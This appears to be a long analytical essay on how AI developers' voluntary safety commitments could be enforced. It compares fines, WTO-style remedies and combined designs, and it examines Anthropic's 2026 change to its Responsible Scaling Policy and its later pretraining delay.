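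For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late pick-ups. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and left the other four as a control group. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 the centres removed the fine without explanation.

Late pick-ups in the six centres rose from an average of 8.0 a week per centre before the fine to 16.4 while it was in force and 18.7 after it ended. In the control group, the average fell from 10.0 to 9.2 and then 8.3. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in a follow-up with ten centres over 18 weeks. This time the researchers had data on individual families, and the increase was largest among those who had already been late most often.

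Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents learned from the fine how the centre would respond to lateness. Before it was introduced, a parent who was late too often might have feared that the centre would exclude the child. The fine gave parents reason to believe that a small charge was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after it was removed. A more popular explanation is that the fine turned a moral duty into a service that parents could buy without feeling guilty, for less than the price of an hour's babysitting. On either explanation, F rose slightly and R, understood broadly to include guilt and fear of something worse, fell by more.

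Later evidence suggests that this result depends heavily on the fine's design. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examined the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and told them that the reason for the fine was the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the children of persistently late parents.

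The town applied the scheme everywhere at once, so there was no control group, and nobody can tell which of its features mattered most. Survey experiments that posed the Israeli situation as a hypothetical also found that fines reduce lateness, though people may behave differently when they are actually stuck at work. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

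The voluntary commitments resemble the day-care contract in that they specify almost no consequence for a breach, although an AI company's breach is far less likely to be detected than a parent's late arrival, which a teacher sees. A developer that now worries vaguely about lawsuits, angry customers and new legislation might be relieved to learn that skipping a test costs $5 million. A small fixed fine could therefore be worse than none, especially if paying it seemed to settle the matter. Regulators can reduce this risk by basing the fine on the developer's revenue and the length of the breach, and by keeping a more serious sanction in reserve.

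### What deters companies in practice

Research on corporate crime offers only modest support for fines alone as a deterrent. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of whether laws, punishments and regulators' actions reduce offending by companies and their managers. They calculated 25 average effects, each for a particular type of intervention and study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Two of those four were for regulatory policy, which includes inspections and the regulator's resources, two were for combinations of measures, and none was for punitive sanctions alone.

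The evidence for inspections was inconsistent too. At the company level, eight estimates that compared groups of companies showed, on average, a significant deterrent effect of regulatory policy, while eighteen based on correlations showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. More rigorous studies also tended to find less deterrence. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis by much the same team, covered 58 studies and again found that only combinations of measures had a consistent effect. The team suggests that regular inspections with some cooperation or education may substantially reduce offending.

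These results do not show that a billion-dollar fine would fail. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm done. Much of the research may therefore have covered companies for which p × F was tiny, and Becker's model predicts little deterrence in that case. Simpson and colleagues also suggest that damage to a company's reputation, rather than prosecution, may explain some of the deterrence that studies do find.

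Enforcement has a better record in pollution control. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviews mainly American research and finds that monitoring and enforcement reduce emissions and substantially reduce later violations, both at the company concerned and at other facilities. One plausible reason for the better record is that regulators can measure what comes out of a pipe. It is harder to measure whether a developer has properly guarded its model weights, so AI regulators may struggle to match these results for breaches less visible than a missing test report.

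Studies of workplace safety come closest to separating the effect of inspections from the effect of fines, but they differ on how strong the evidence is. The review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, and that the effect of fines is uncertain. It rated the evidence as low or very low quality. The Institute for Work & Health, a research organisation, found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to citations and penalties. Both findings are compatible with the view that a fine works best when it follows an inspection, but neither shows how large the fine has to be.

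A penalty can deter a first breach only if companies respond to penalties they have not yet suffered. EHS Today's *Study* (2016) quotes the institute's president, Cam Mustard, as saying that inspections resulting in penalties work much better than the possibility of an inspection. If that held for AI, penalties would mostly prevent second breaches. The pollution research is more encouraging, because facilities behaved better after a regulator acted against one of their neighbours.

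That effect relies on the regulator's reputation, which Shimshack says tends to fade, and a new AI regulator would not have one. Until it had punished somebody, each developer would have to guess p, and an optimistic developer would guess low. Shimshack also reports some support, with important caveats, for punishing repeat offenders more heavily. For frontier AI, this would give the first breach the smallest penalty, even though one untested release could do most of the damage. To deter a first breach, a regulator would need a substantial penalty for it and enough inspections for developers to believe they might have to pay.

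## What does a remedy do that a penalty does not?

A remedy, unlike a penalty, ends once the party in breach complies. The largest working example of enforcement by remedy is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members promise each other to limit tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. The WTO cannot fine a country for breaking these promises, so it relies almost entirely on remedies. Some proposed sanctions for AI developers borrow from the WTO.

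### How the WTO deals with a breach

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets out what happens when one country believes that another's subsidy breaks the rules.

1. The complaining country asks for talks. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, normally of three experts from countries outside the dispute.
2. The panel rules on whether the subsidy breaks the rules, and either side can appeal on points of law. The ruling takes effect when the members adopt it, which they do automatically unless they all agree not to. As a general rule this should take nine months from the creation of the panel, or 12 with an appeal.
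3. If the subsidy does break the rules, the panel recommends that the country bring it into line. The panel can suggest how.
4. A country that can't comply at once gets a compliance period. If the two sides cannot agree on its length, an arbitrator sets it, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. If they later disagree about whether the country has done enough, a panel decides that too.
5. If the period ends without compliance, the two sides negotiate over compensation, which is voluntary.
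6. If they have not agreed within 20 days, the complaining country can ask to suspend trade concessions, which in practice means raising tariffs on the other country's exports. The amount must be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the continuing harm to the complaining country. An arbitrator settles any argument about the amount. The tariffs must end when the other country complies or the two sides settle.

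Under these guidelines, about 29 months can pass between the complaint and the first sanction: two for talks, 12 for the ruling and appeal, and 15 for compliance. Many disputes take much longer, as Auld, Del Savio and Feris (2024) point out in *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court*.

Under WTO rules, a country that complies on the last day of the compliance period owes nothing for the harm it caused in the meantime. This is unusual because, as *Remedies and Compliance* (Vidigal 2022) explains, general international law requires a state that breaks an obligation both to stop and to repair the damage. WTO panels only tell it to stop. Even the tariffs in step 6 do not compensate anyone, since the exporters who lost sales receive no money and consumers in the complaining country pay higher prices.

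Most disputes never reach step 6. By the end of 2019, countries had made 535 requests for talks, which led to 205 panel reports, and only 14 disputes had reached arbitration over the size of a sanction. Vidigal infers that the earlier steps produced a satisfactory outcome in more than 90% of cases. That seems too generous, because a complaining country may have given up, particularly if it is too small for its tariffs to hurt. Auld and colleagues report that only one of the world's least-developed countries has ever brought a case. Still, the figures suggest that a ruling often gets results even when sanctions are only a distant threat.

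### Appealing into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. On 24 November 2026, a group of 132 members proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the body had created rights and obligations that were not in the agreements.

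Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. A country that loses can therefore stop the procedure at step 2 by appealing to a body with no judges, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the director of the WTO's legal affairs division counted 25 such appeals, and there were four in the past year.

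The system has not collapsed, however. Sixty-one members have joined an interim arrangement under which arbitrators hear appeals instead, and it has resolved two appeals so far. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* adds that in two years members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes among themselves. Many countries evidently would rather end a dispute than prolong it, even when they could block the ruling.

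Delay particularly weakens forward-looking remedies, because the violator loses nothing while an appeal is pending. A penalty counted from the day of the breach would keep growing during that time. Anybody designing remedies for AI developers would need to ensure that appeals are heard quickly or that the remedy applies until they are decided.

### Can a country breach and pay?

Scholars have long disagreed about whether WTO sanctions exist to induce compliance or to restore the balance between the countries in a dispute. If the purpose is compliance, a country that accepts the sanctions and keeps the disputed policy is still breaking its obligations. If it is balance, the sanctions make up for the breach and the country may keep the policy. The same question would arise if a developer paid for skipping a promised safety test, because it would be unclear whether it still owed the public that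 test.

*The Economic Structure of Renegotiation and Dispute Resolution in the WTO/GATT System* (Schwartz and Sykes, 2002) argues that countries may break a trade commitment if they compensate the countries harmed. It treats a trade agreement as a contract whose parties could not foresee every circumstance. Keeping a promise sometimes costs one side more than it benefits the other, and economists call breaking such a promise an efficient breach.

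Suppose dropping a subsidy would cost one government $10 million and be worth $6 million to another. (Schwartz and Sykes measure costs in political support, but money is easier to follow.) If the first government keeps the subsidy and pays the second $6 million, the first is $4 million better off than if it had dropped the subsidy, and the second is no worse off. A $15 million sanction would force the first government to comply and eliminate that $4 million gain. On this view, the WTO limits sanctions to the continuing harm so that countries can make this choice.

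Lawyers call this a liability rule, which lets a party break its promise if it compensates the other side for the harm. Under the alternative, a property rule, the party would need the other side's permission. Schwartz and Sykes think a property rule would work badly at the WTO, which then had 144 members, because each affected country could hold out for more compensation. They even argue that governments created the WTO's formal sanctions to reduce the consequences of a breach, since countries had begun to retaliate excessively on their own.

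Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, argues that a country found in breach has a legal obligation to comply. He points out that under the rules, compensation and sanctions are "temporary", neither is preferable to full compliance, and a dispute stays on the agenda until it is resolved. The rules also specify that a country has no obligation to withdraw a measure that harms others but breaks no rule. This would be an odd thing to specify if countries had no obligation to withdraw measures that did break the rules.

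Jackson also objects to buying out on policy grounds, because it favours rich countries, which can more easily afford the price. And in an ordinary contract the parties who negotiate a payment are usually the ones who suffer from the breach, whereas at the WTO governments negotiate and traders bear much of the loss. *Efficient Breach, Reliance and Contract Remedies at the WTO* makes a similar objection and adds that the right sanction is hard to calculate from trade that never took place.

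Schwartz and Sykes answer that calling compliance "preferred" does not make it compulsory. They argue that if WTO members had wanted to force compliance, they would have allowed larger sanctions. When the European Union refused to change its banana tariffs, the United States argued that its sanctions did not need to match the harm because they were meant to secure prompt compliance. The arbitrators agreed about the purpose but rejected sanctions "of a punitive nature".

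Three disputes show how hard it is to fit the practice to either theory:

- In 2002 the WTO allowed the European Union to retaliate against American tax breaks for exporters by up to $4.04 billion a year. The EU did so, and the United States eventually changed the law in a way that the EU accepted. This supports the compliance theory. But special rules apply to prohibited subsidies, and the arbitrators based the figure on the size of the subsidy rather than the harm to the EU, so the case says little about a sanction limited to the harm.
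- In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate by $116.8 million a year against the EU's ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle, and Canada by C$11.3 million. Both did so for a long time, and the dispute ended in a settlement instead of compliance. The EU behaved much as Schwartz and Sykes would predict of a government that considered the ban worth the price.
- In 2009 Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies. The arbitrators set two amounts of about $147 million a year each, one of them calculated for the fiscal year 2006. Brazil never used this right, and accepted a settlement that left the United States short of full compliance. Buying out describes the result fairly well, although the threat of retaliation presumably helped Brazil to get it.

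Vidigal's later analysis covers all 16 disputes in which the WTO authorised retaliation up to June 2022. Going by his account, six ended with a change of conduct that the complaining country accepted as compliance, and two ended in a settlement. The other eight ended in partial compliance, a truce, a wider tariff war or no change.

He nevertheless thinks that complaining countries want compliance. They agree to delays, keep negotiating after they have won the right to retaliate, and aim their tariffs at politically powerful industries that will lobby for a change. A government that wanted to restore a balance would do better to spread small tariffs widely and keep the revenue. He says that in more than 70% of the disputes, countries never used their right to retaliate, but his table shows that they used it in six of the 16, so the share is closer to 60%.

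This is good evidence of what complaining countries want, but weaker evidence of what violators believe they are allowed to do. Jackson seems to have the better reading of the text, and Schwartz and Sykes the better explanation of the limit on sanctions. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds elements of both views in the case law, which treats compliance as the general purpose but generally gives priority to rebalancing when setting the amount. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, rejects the idea that retaliation rebalances anything. A sanction that aims at compliance but can't exceed the continuing harm will fail whenever the breach is worth more to the violator than that harm.

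### What the $60 billion developer keeps

The developer in the earlier example has annual revenue of $60 billion, and its new model raises that revenue by 5% while it is on sale. This time, the model would fail the promised outside test and need a year's work to pass, so keeping the promise means keeping it off the market for a year. The developer skips the test and releases the model on day 0. Six months later, a regulator finds the developer in breach and gives it another six months to comply. On the last day of that period, the developer takes the model off sale.

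By then the developer has earned 5% of a year's revenue, or $3 billion, half of that after the regulator ruled against it. A purely forward-looking remedy lets the developer keep the whole amount, because it complied on time.

The table compares this with three alternatives. The last column assumes that the regulator has a 25% chance of catching the developer and that an uncaught developer also earns $3 billion. As before, the figures count extra revenue as gain and leave out bad publicity.

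| Response to the breach | Developer owes if caught | Gain left if caught | Average gain at a 25% chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking remedy only | $0 | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |
| Penalty of $10 million a day from day 0 | $3.65 billion | −$0.65 billion | $2.09 billion |
| Repayment of the gains | $3.00 billion | $0 | $2.25 billion |
| Fine of $10 million a day after the compliance period | $0 | $3.00 billion | $3.00 billion |

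The model earns about $8.2 million a day, so a fine of $10 million a day, starting when the compliance period ends, makes it unprofitable to continue past that deadline. The fine has no effect on anything the developer did before then.

Repaying the gains removes the profit only from breaches that the regulator discovers, so a developer can still expect to profit from a breach whenever the chance of detection is below 100%. Someone must also estimate the gains, which is hard for extra sales and harder for a lasting lead over competitors.

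The penalty from day 0 is the only one of the four that can make a breach unprofitable on average, but $10 million a day is far too low. If the chance of detection is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $12 billion in total, or about $33 million a day, to deter the developer.

Slower procedures make a forward-looking remedy weaker. If the regulator took 29 months, as the WTO's guidelines allow, the developer could earn about $7.25 billion before facing any sanction, assuming the model kept selling at the same rate. More probably, the developer would have replaced the model by then and could comply by withdrawing a product few people still used.

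The same arithmetic may help explain why the threat of retaliation failed to stop countries from breaking trade rules. Bown (2002) observed in *The Economics of Trade Disputes* that economists had no convincing explanation for this. One plausible reason is that a country that expects to comply at the deadline doesn't expect any retaliation.

### When a remedy works better

A remedy still has an advantage over a penalty when nobody knows exactly what a promise requires. Vidigal notes that governments often genuinely disagree about their obligations, and that a WTO ruling identifies which part of a policy breaks the rules. In disputes over shrimp, used tyres and seal products, for example, the Appellate Body found that countries were allowed to have their policies but had applied them in a discriminatory way, so they could fix the discrimination and keep the policies.

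Many AI commitments would benefit from similar treatment. The Accord calls for "robust internal controls" without defining "robust." Fining the first company whose controls fall short would punish it for failing to guess what a regulator had in mind. If a ruling instead identified what was missing and gave the company three months to fix it, every company would learn what the word means. Fining the next company would then be much easier to justify.

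Remedies also suit honest mistakes. If an employee forgets to send one model to the outside laboratory, a compliance period gets the test done without a fine that would deter nobody. It may also encourage developers to report their own mistakes, since they risk little by doing so. But a dishonest developer will also say it forgot. A regulator can check whether the developer reported the problem itself, how quickly it acted and whether it has used the same excuse before.

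Remedies have another advantage when sanctions hurt the party that imposes them. Trade retaliation does this because tariffs harm the retaliating country's own consumers and industries. Kohler (2004) discusses disputes between Europe and the United States in which lasting non-compliance and retaliation probably damaged both economies, though he argues that this can still make political sense. The problem is worst for small countries. In 2007 Antigua won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year over American restrictions on online gambling, but it never did, and the United States did not change its conduct.

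A threat of retaliation that lapses when the other side complies costs much less than retaliation itself, provided that the other side believes it. In 2015 the WTO authorised Canada to retaliate over American meat-labelling rules by about C$1.05 billion a year, and Mexico by about $228 million. The United States changed the rules before either country retaliated. Vidigal concludes that retaliation works best as a threat, and adds that its cost is useful because a country willing to hurt itself shows how seriously it takes the breach.

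The 16 disputes do not support him very clearly. Countries complied in three of the six where the other side retaliated and in three of the ten where it did not. But these are small numbers, and many disputes in which the threat worked would have ended long before this stage.

For AI, the argument applies mainly to suspensions and bans. A government that suspends a widely used model may disrupt hospitals, businesses and its own agencies, so it would much prefer that the threat alone secure compliance. A fine costs the government little to collect, so it has less reason to hold one back.

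A remedy may keep a party inside the agreement. Schwartz and Sykes argue that countries sometimes cannot comply with WTO rules for domestic political reasons, and that everyone is better off if such a country accepts sanctions for a time than if it is expelled. An AI developer can leave a voluntary commitment far more easily than a country can leave the WTO. If the first breach brings a ruinous fine, a developer that expects to breach a commitment may withdraw from the agreement instead, and may drop its other commitments too. It has less reason to leave if it gets a month to correct the problem.

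### When the harm cannot be undone

A remedy is least useful when the effects of a breach cannot be reversed. If a developer promises to have a model tested before publishing its weights, then publishes them untested, anyone can copy them within hours. A regulator can order the developer to remove the files and run the test, but the copies will remain whatever the test finds. The same is true of stolen weights, or of dangerous biological instructions that a model has given to someone who should not have them.

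The WTO has met this problem with its 2022 agreement to limit subsidies that contribute to overfishing, which its members chose to enforce through the usual trade procedure. Auld and colleagues argue that the procedure suits the agreement poorly, because trade sanctions have generally depended on how much trade the complaining country has lost, whereas the damage here is a shrinking stock of fish. A country that can't show it lost trade may be unable to retaliate, even though every country has fewer fish. Slow proceedings make this worse, since a subsidised fleet can keep fishing while the case continues.

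A safety commitment protects the public, most of whom have no contract with the developer and would take no part in negotiating compensation. If a model causes no visible accident during the compliance period, the measured harm is zero, and a sanction equal to that harm would also be zero, even though people may have faced a serious risk without knowing it.

Letting a developer breach a commitment and pay for it could still be acceptable in theory if the price reflected the risk. Suppose selling the failing model for a year adds a 5% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, and a developer certain to pay that much would keep the model off the market, because it would gain only $3 billion from selling it. But if the regulator put the chance at 2%, it would set the price at $2 billion, and the developer would sell the model. Nobody can currently estimate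 such probabilities well enough to choose confidently between 2% and 5%, so for dangers of this kind, forbidding the breach seems safer than setting a price for it.

### Combining the two

Regulators can combine penalties and remedies, as even the WTO has occasionally done. In a 2003 decision in an aircraft dispute between Brazil and Canada, the arbitrators allowed Brazil to impose sanctions worth 120% of Canada's subsidy because Canada had said it would not withdraw the subsidy. The sanctions totaled $247.7 million, including about $41 million for the extra 20%. Brazil never imposed the sanctions, and the two countries reached an unspoken truce after each had won the right to retaliate against the other.

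A regulator could make a developer repay more than it gained from a breach. Having to repay 120% of the gains would deter a breach only if the probability of detection was above about 83%. If that probability was 25%, the repayment would have to be more than four times the gains. A modest surcharge therefore suits breaches that are easy to discover, such as a missing safety report, but would do little to deter secret ones.

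Another option is to stop the breach during the compliance period. If the $60 billion developer had to take its model off sale on the day of the ruling, it would have earned $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion, and the public would have faced the untested model for half as long. A suspension would improve safety greatly but deterrence less, because it doesn't affect developers that escape detection. At a detection probability of 25%, the total sanction would still have to exceed $10.5 billion, compared with $12 billion without the suspension.

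Some trade agreements also shift the harm of delay from the complaining country to the violator. Vidigal describes regional agreements that give violators much less time to comply than the WTO does. Many of these agreements let the complaining country retaliate as soon as that time runs out, and the violator then has to prove that it has complied or that the sanctions are excessive. An AI regulator could likewise keep a model off sale until the developer shows that the model has passed the test.

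A regulator could also start with a remedy and add penalties for a second breach. American consent orders work roughly this way. A company settles with a regulator, accepts rules for its future conduct and faces penalties if it violates them. This approach is fair to a company that did not understand its obligations, but it means a company risks little by a first breach.

A better design for frontier AI might be a penalty that runs from day 0, which the regulator waives if the developer reports the breach itself, corrects it within 30 days and repays what it gained. Suppose the $60 billion developer discovers on day 10 that it forgot the test, reports this and withdraws the model. It would repay about $82 million and owe no fine. If it hid the problem for six months, it would owe the full penalty from day 0. The waiver should cover only breaches that the developer can still correct, such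 as a late report or a skipped test on a model that it can take offline, but not the publication of an untested model's weights.

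## Can a developer withdraw a commitment without penalty?

A developer can usually withdraw a commitment without penalty, although it may lose some goodwill. Penalties and remedies both depend on a breach, and a developer can avoid a breach by ending its commitment first. The clearest example is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause AI development if its safeguards were inadequate.

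### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the October 2024 revision as maintaining the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

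The pledge had an exception in a footnote to version 2.2, the last version before the change. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict standard, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, is now one of the industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Promises to delay a model remain only in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly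 capable" models, which the policy roughly defines as those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
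| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one has weak safeguards | Nothing about delay |

The last situation, which the policy does not list, applies when the first two don't, and it seems the most likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation it is in, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure. The latest version of the policy, in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on competitors.

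Anthropic's main argument is that risk depends on the whole industry. If one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus tied himself to the mast because he expected to want to be released, and a pledge to pause is likewise most useful when the developer most wants to drop it.

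Critics also objected that Anthropic had changed the nature of the promise. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* argued that the old text read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had meant its pledge to depend on other companies, it could have written that. The footnote weakens this objection slightly, but Anthropic could have used it only by pointing to a reckless competitor. Version 3.0 says that the situation Anthropic feared "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic gave up the pledge based on a forecast.

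Kaplan also said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". This is hard to reconcile with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which claims that one company's responsible practices spread to the rest. Amodei says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Both claims could be true if competitors copy practices that are easy to adopt but would never copy a pause. Still, if Amodei is right about how much influence Anthropic has, Kaplan was probably too quick to assume that a pause would achieve nothing.

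The change did not breach the policy, which Anthropic had always been free to rewrite. It fits less well with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back a model that was too risky. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul commitments let each company revise its approach, and that it has published its reasons for the change. The Seoul text sets no penalty, so nobody has had to decide whether that answer is good enough.

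### Promises that depend on competitors

Other developers had written similar conditions into their frameworks earlier. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and check that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's looser February 2025 framework, Google's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

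A developer that relaxes its safeguards under such a clause has neither breached its commitment nor withdrawn it. But these clauses could trigger one another. Suppose developer A releases a model with weak safeguards, and B lowers its own in response. C can then cite two competitors, including one with a good reputation, to justify doing the same. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would slow this down, but each company's safeguards could still end up much weaker than when it started.

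These clauses could also work in the other direction, with each developer promising to pause if the others do, but developers would need a way to check that the others had paused. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, and said that the leading companies would need to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that the company meant it. His doubt would matter less if outsiders could verify a slowdown, because developers would not have to trust their competitors' statements.

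### Why the law usually allows it

A public promise is not usually a contract, because a contract generally requires an exchange. A developer that publicly promises to test its models gets nothing specific in return, and much of the wording of such promises would be too vague for a court to enforce.

A promise to the public can become a contract if it asks people to do something. In the English case of *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. Louisa Carlill used it, caught influenza and won the £100 in court. The advertisement also said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity, which helped convince the judges that the offer was serious. Safety frameworks rarely offer anyone a reward or ask readers to do anything.

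American courts may enforce a promise made without an exchange if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, that person did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. Lawyers call this promissory estoppel, which English courts generally accept only as a defence. Suppose a hospital group spends $2 million connecting its systems to a model because the developer has promised outside tests of every release, and the developer drops the promise a month later. The hospitals could identify their loss, but they would also have to show that it was reasonable to expect the promise to last. That would be difficult if the developer, like Anthropic, called the policy "a living document" in its text. Even if the hospitals won, the court might award them the wasted $2 million without ordering the outside tests.

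The hospitals would be much better protected if they wrote the tests into their own contract. The developer would then still owe them the tests even if it changed its public policy. Large customers, including governments, could do this now, without new legislation.

Openly changing a policy differs from breaking it while claiming to follow it. A developer that announces it has stopped outside testing lets customers decide whether they still want its models. If it stops while its website still promises the tests, it misleads them, and laws against deception may apply. An unannounced edit to the policy falls between the two, because a customer who misses it may know no more than a customer who was deceived. Zhu found many such edits. California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes.

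The main commitments are easy to leave. The 2023 White House text states only an intention to continue, and the Accord has no terms on withdrawal. A company that leaves the Seoul commitments is expected to explain why, and one that leaves the EU Code must show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's own policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, but it need not give the public advance notice. Version 3.0 took effect the day Anthropic announced it.

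The default in international law is nearly the opposite. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. If a treaty had the Accord's wording, its signatories probably couldn't withdraw, because the wording doesn't mention withdrawal.

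### What withdrawal costs in practice

A developer that lawfully withdraws a commitment can still lose staff, customers and investors. Amodei says recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices. If so, some should leave or stay away when it abandons one. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before December. Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns and spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters in November. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

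This damage is real but hard to attribute to the February change. Much of the criticism was about using AI to build its successors, which many of the critics would have opposed even if the old pledge had stayed in place.

There is little sign that customers minded. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor page. Its stock market flotation in November raised a record $81 billion. Another developer considering dropping a promise would probably conclude from these figures that R, the reputational cost in the deterrence formula, is small, although Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster with the pledge in place.

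### The November delay and the share price

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic planned to use the delay, of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one, although Amodei proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

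Nine months after dropping its promise to delay models, Anthropic therefore delayed one for six weeks. Amodei described the company's measures as voluntary and unilateral, and nothing in the policy's appendix on competitors appears to have required the delay. Version 3.1 of the policy had already clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic 2026, change log). The delay is some evidence that a developer can slow down alone, though six weeks is much easier to sustain than an open-ended pause.

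Without a promise, however, Anthropic can resume pretraining whenever it likes, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much it has given up. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that a fake pause would probably provoke a whistleblower. METR's staff inside the company might settle the question, if their role covers it.

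Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% that day, at $106.45, which raised its market value by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion. It is tempting to conclude that investors reward caution. But many other things were happening:

- The shares had already risen by 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), before anybody had read the announcement.
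- They had recently fallen below their offer price of $83, so some investors may have been looking for a bargain. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, suggests this as a partial cause and reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4% on the same day.
- The shares joined MSCI's global indices at the close of trading. Funds that track an index have to buy what is in it, although The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100.
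- There were rumours of high November revenue, and reports that Anthropic had found weaknesses in a type of encryption. The encryption reports might have persuaded investors that its models were further ahead than they had thought.

Economists usually isolate the effect of an announcement by comparing the day's price change with how the share normally moves relative to the market. Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days before the announcement, far too few to establish how its shares normally move. Even if the delay caused the rise, investors may have liked it for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as the prospect of legislation that slows competitors too.

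Anthropic had no listed shares when it dropped its pledge in February, so there was no market reaction that could show the financial penalty for withdrawing a promise.

### When keeping a promise costs more

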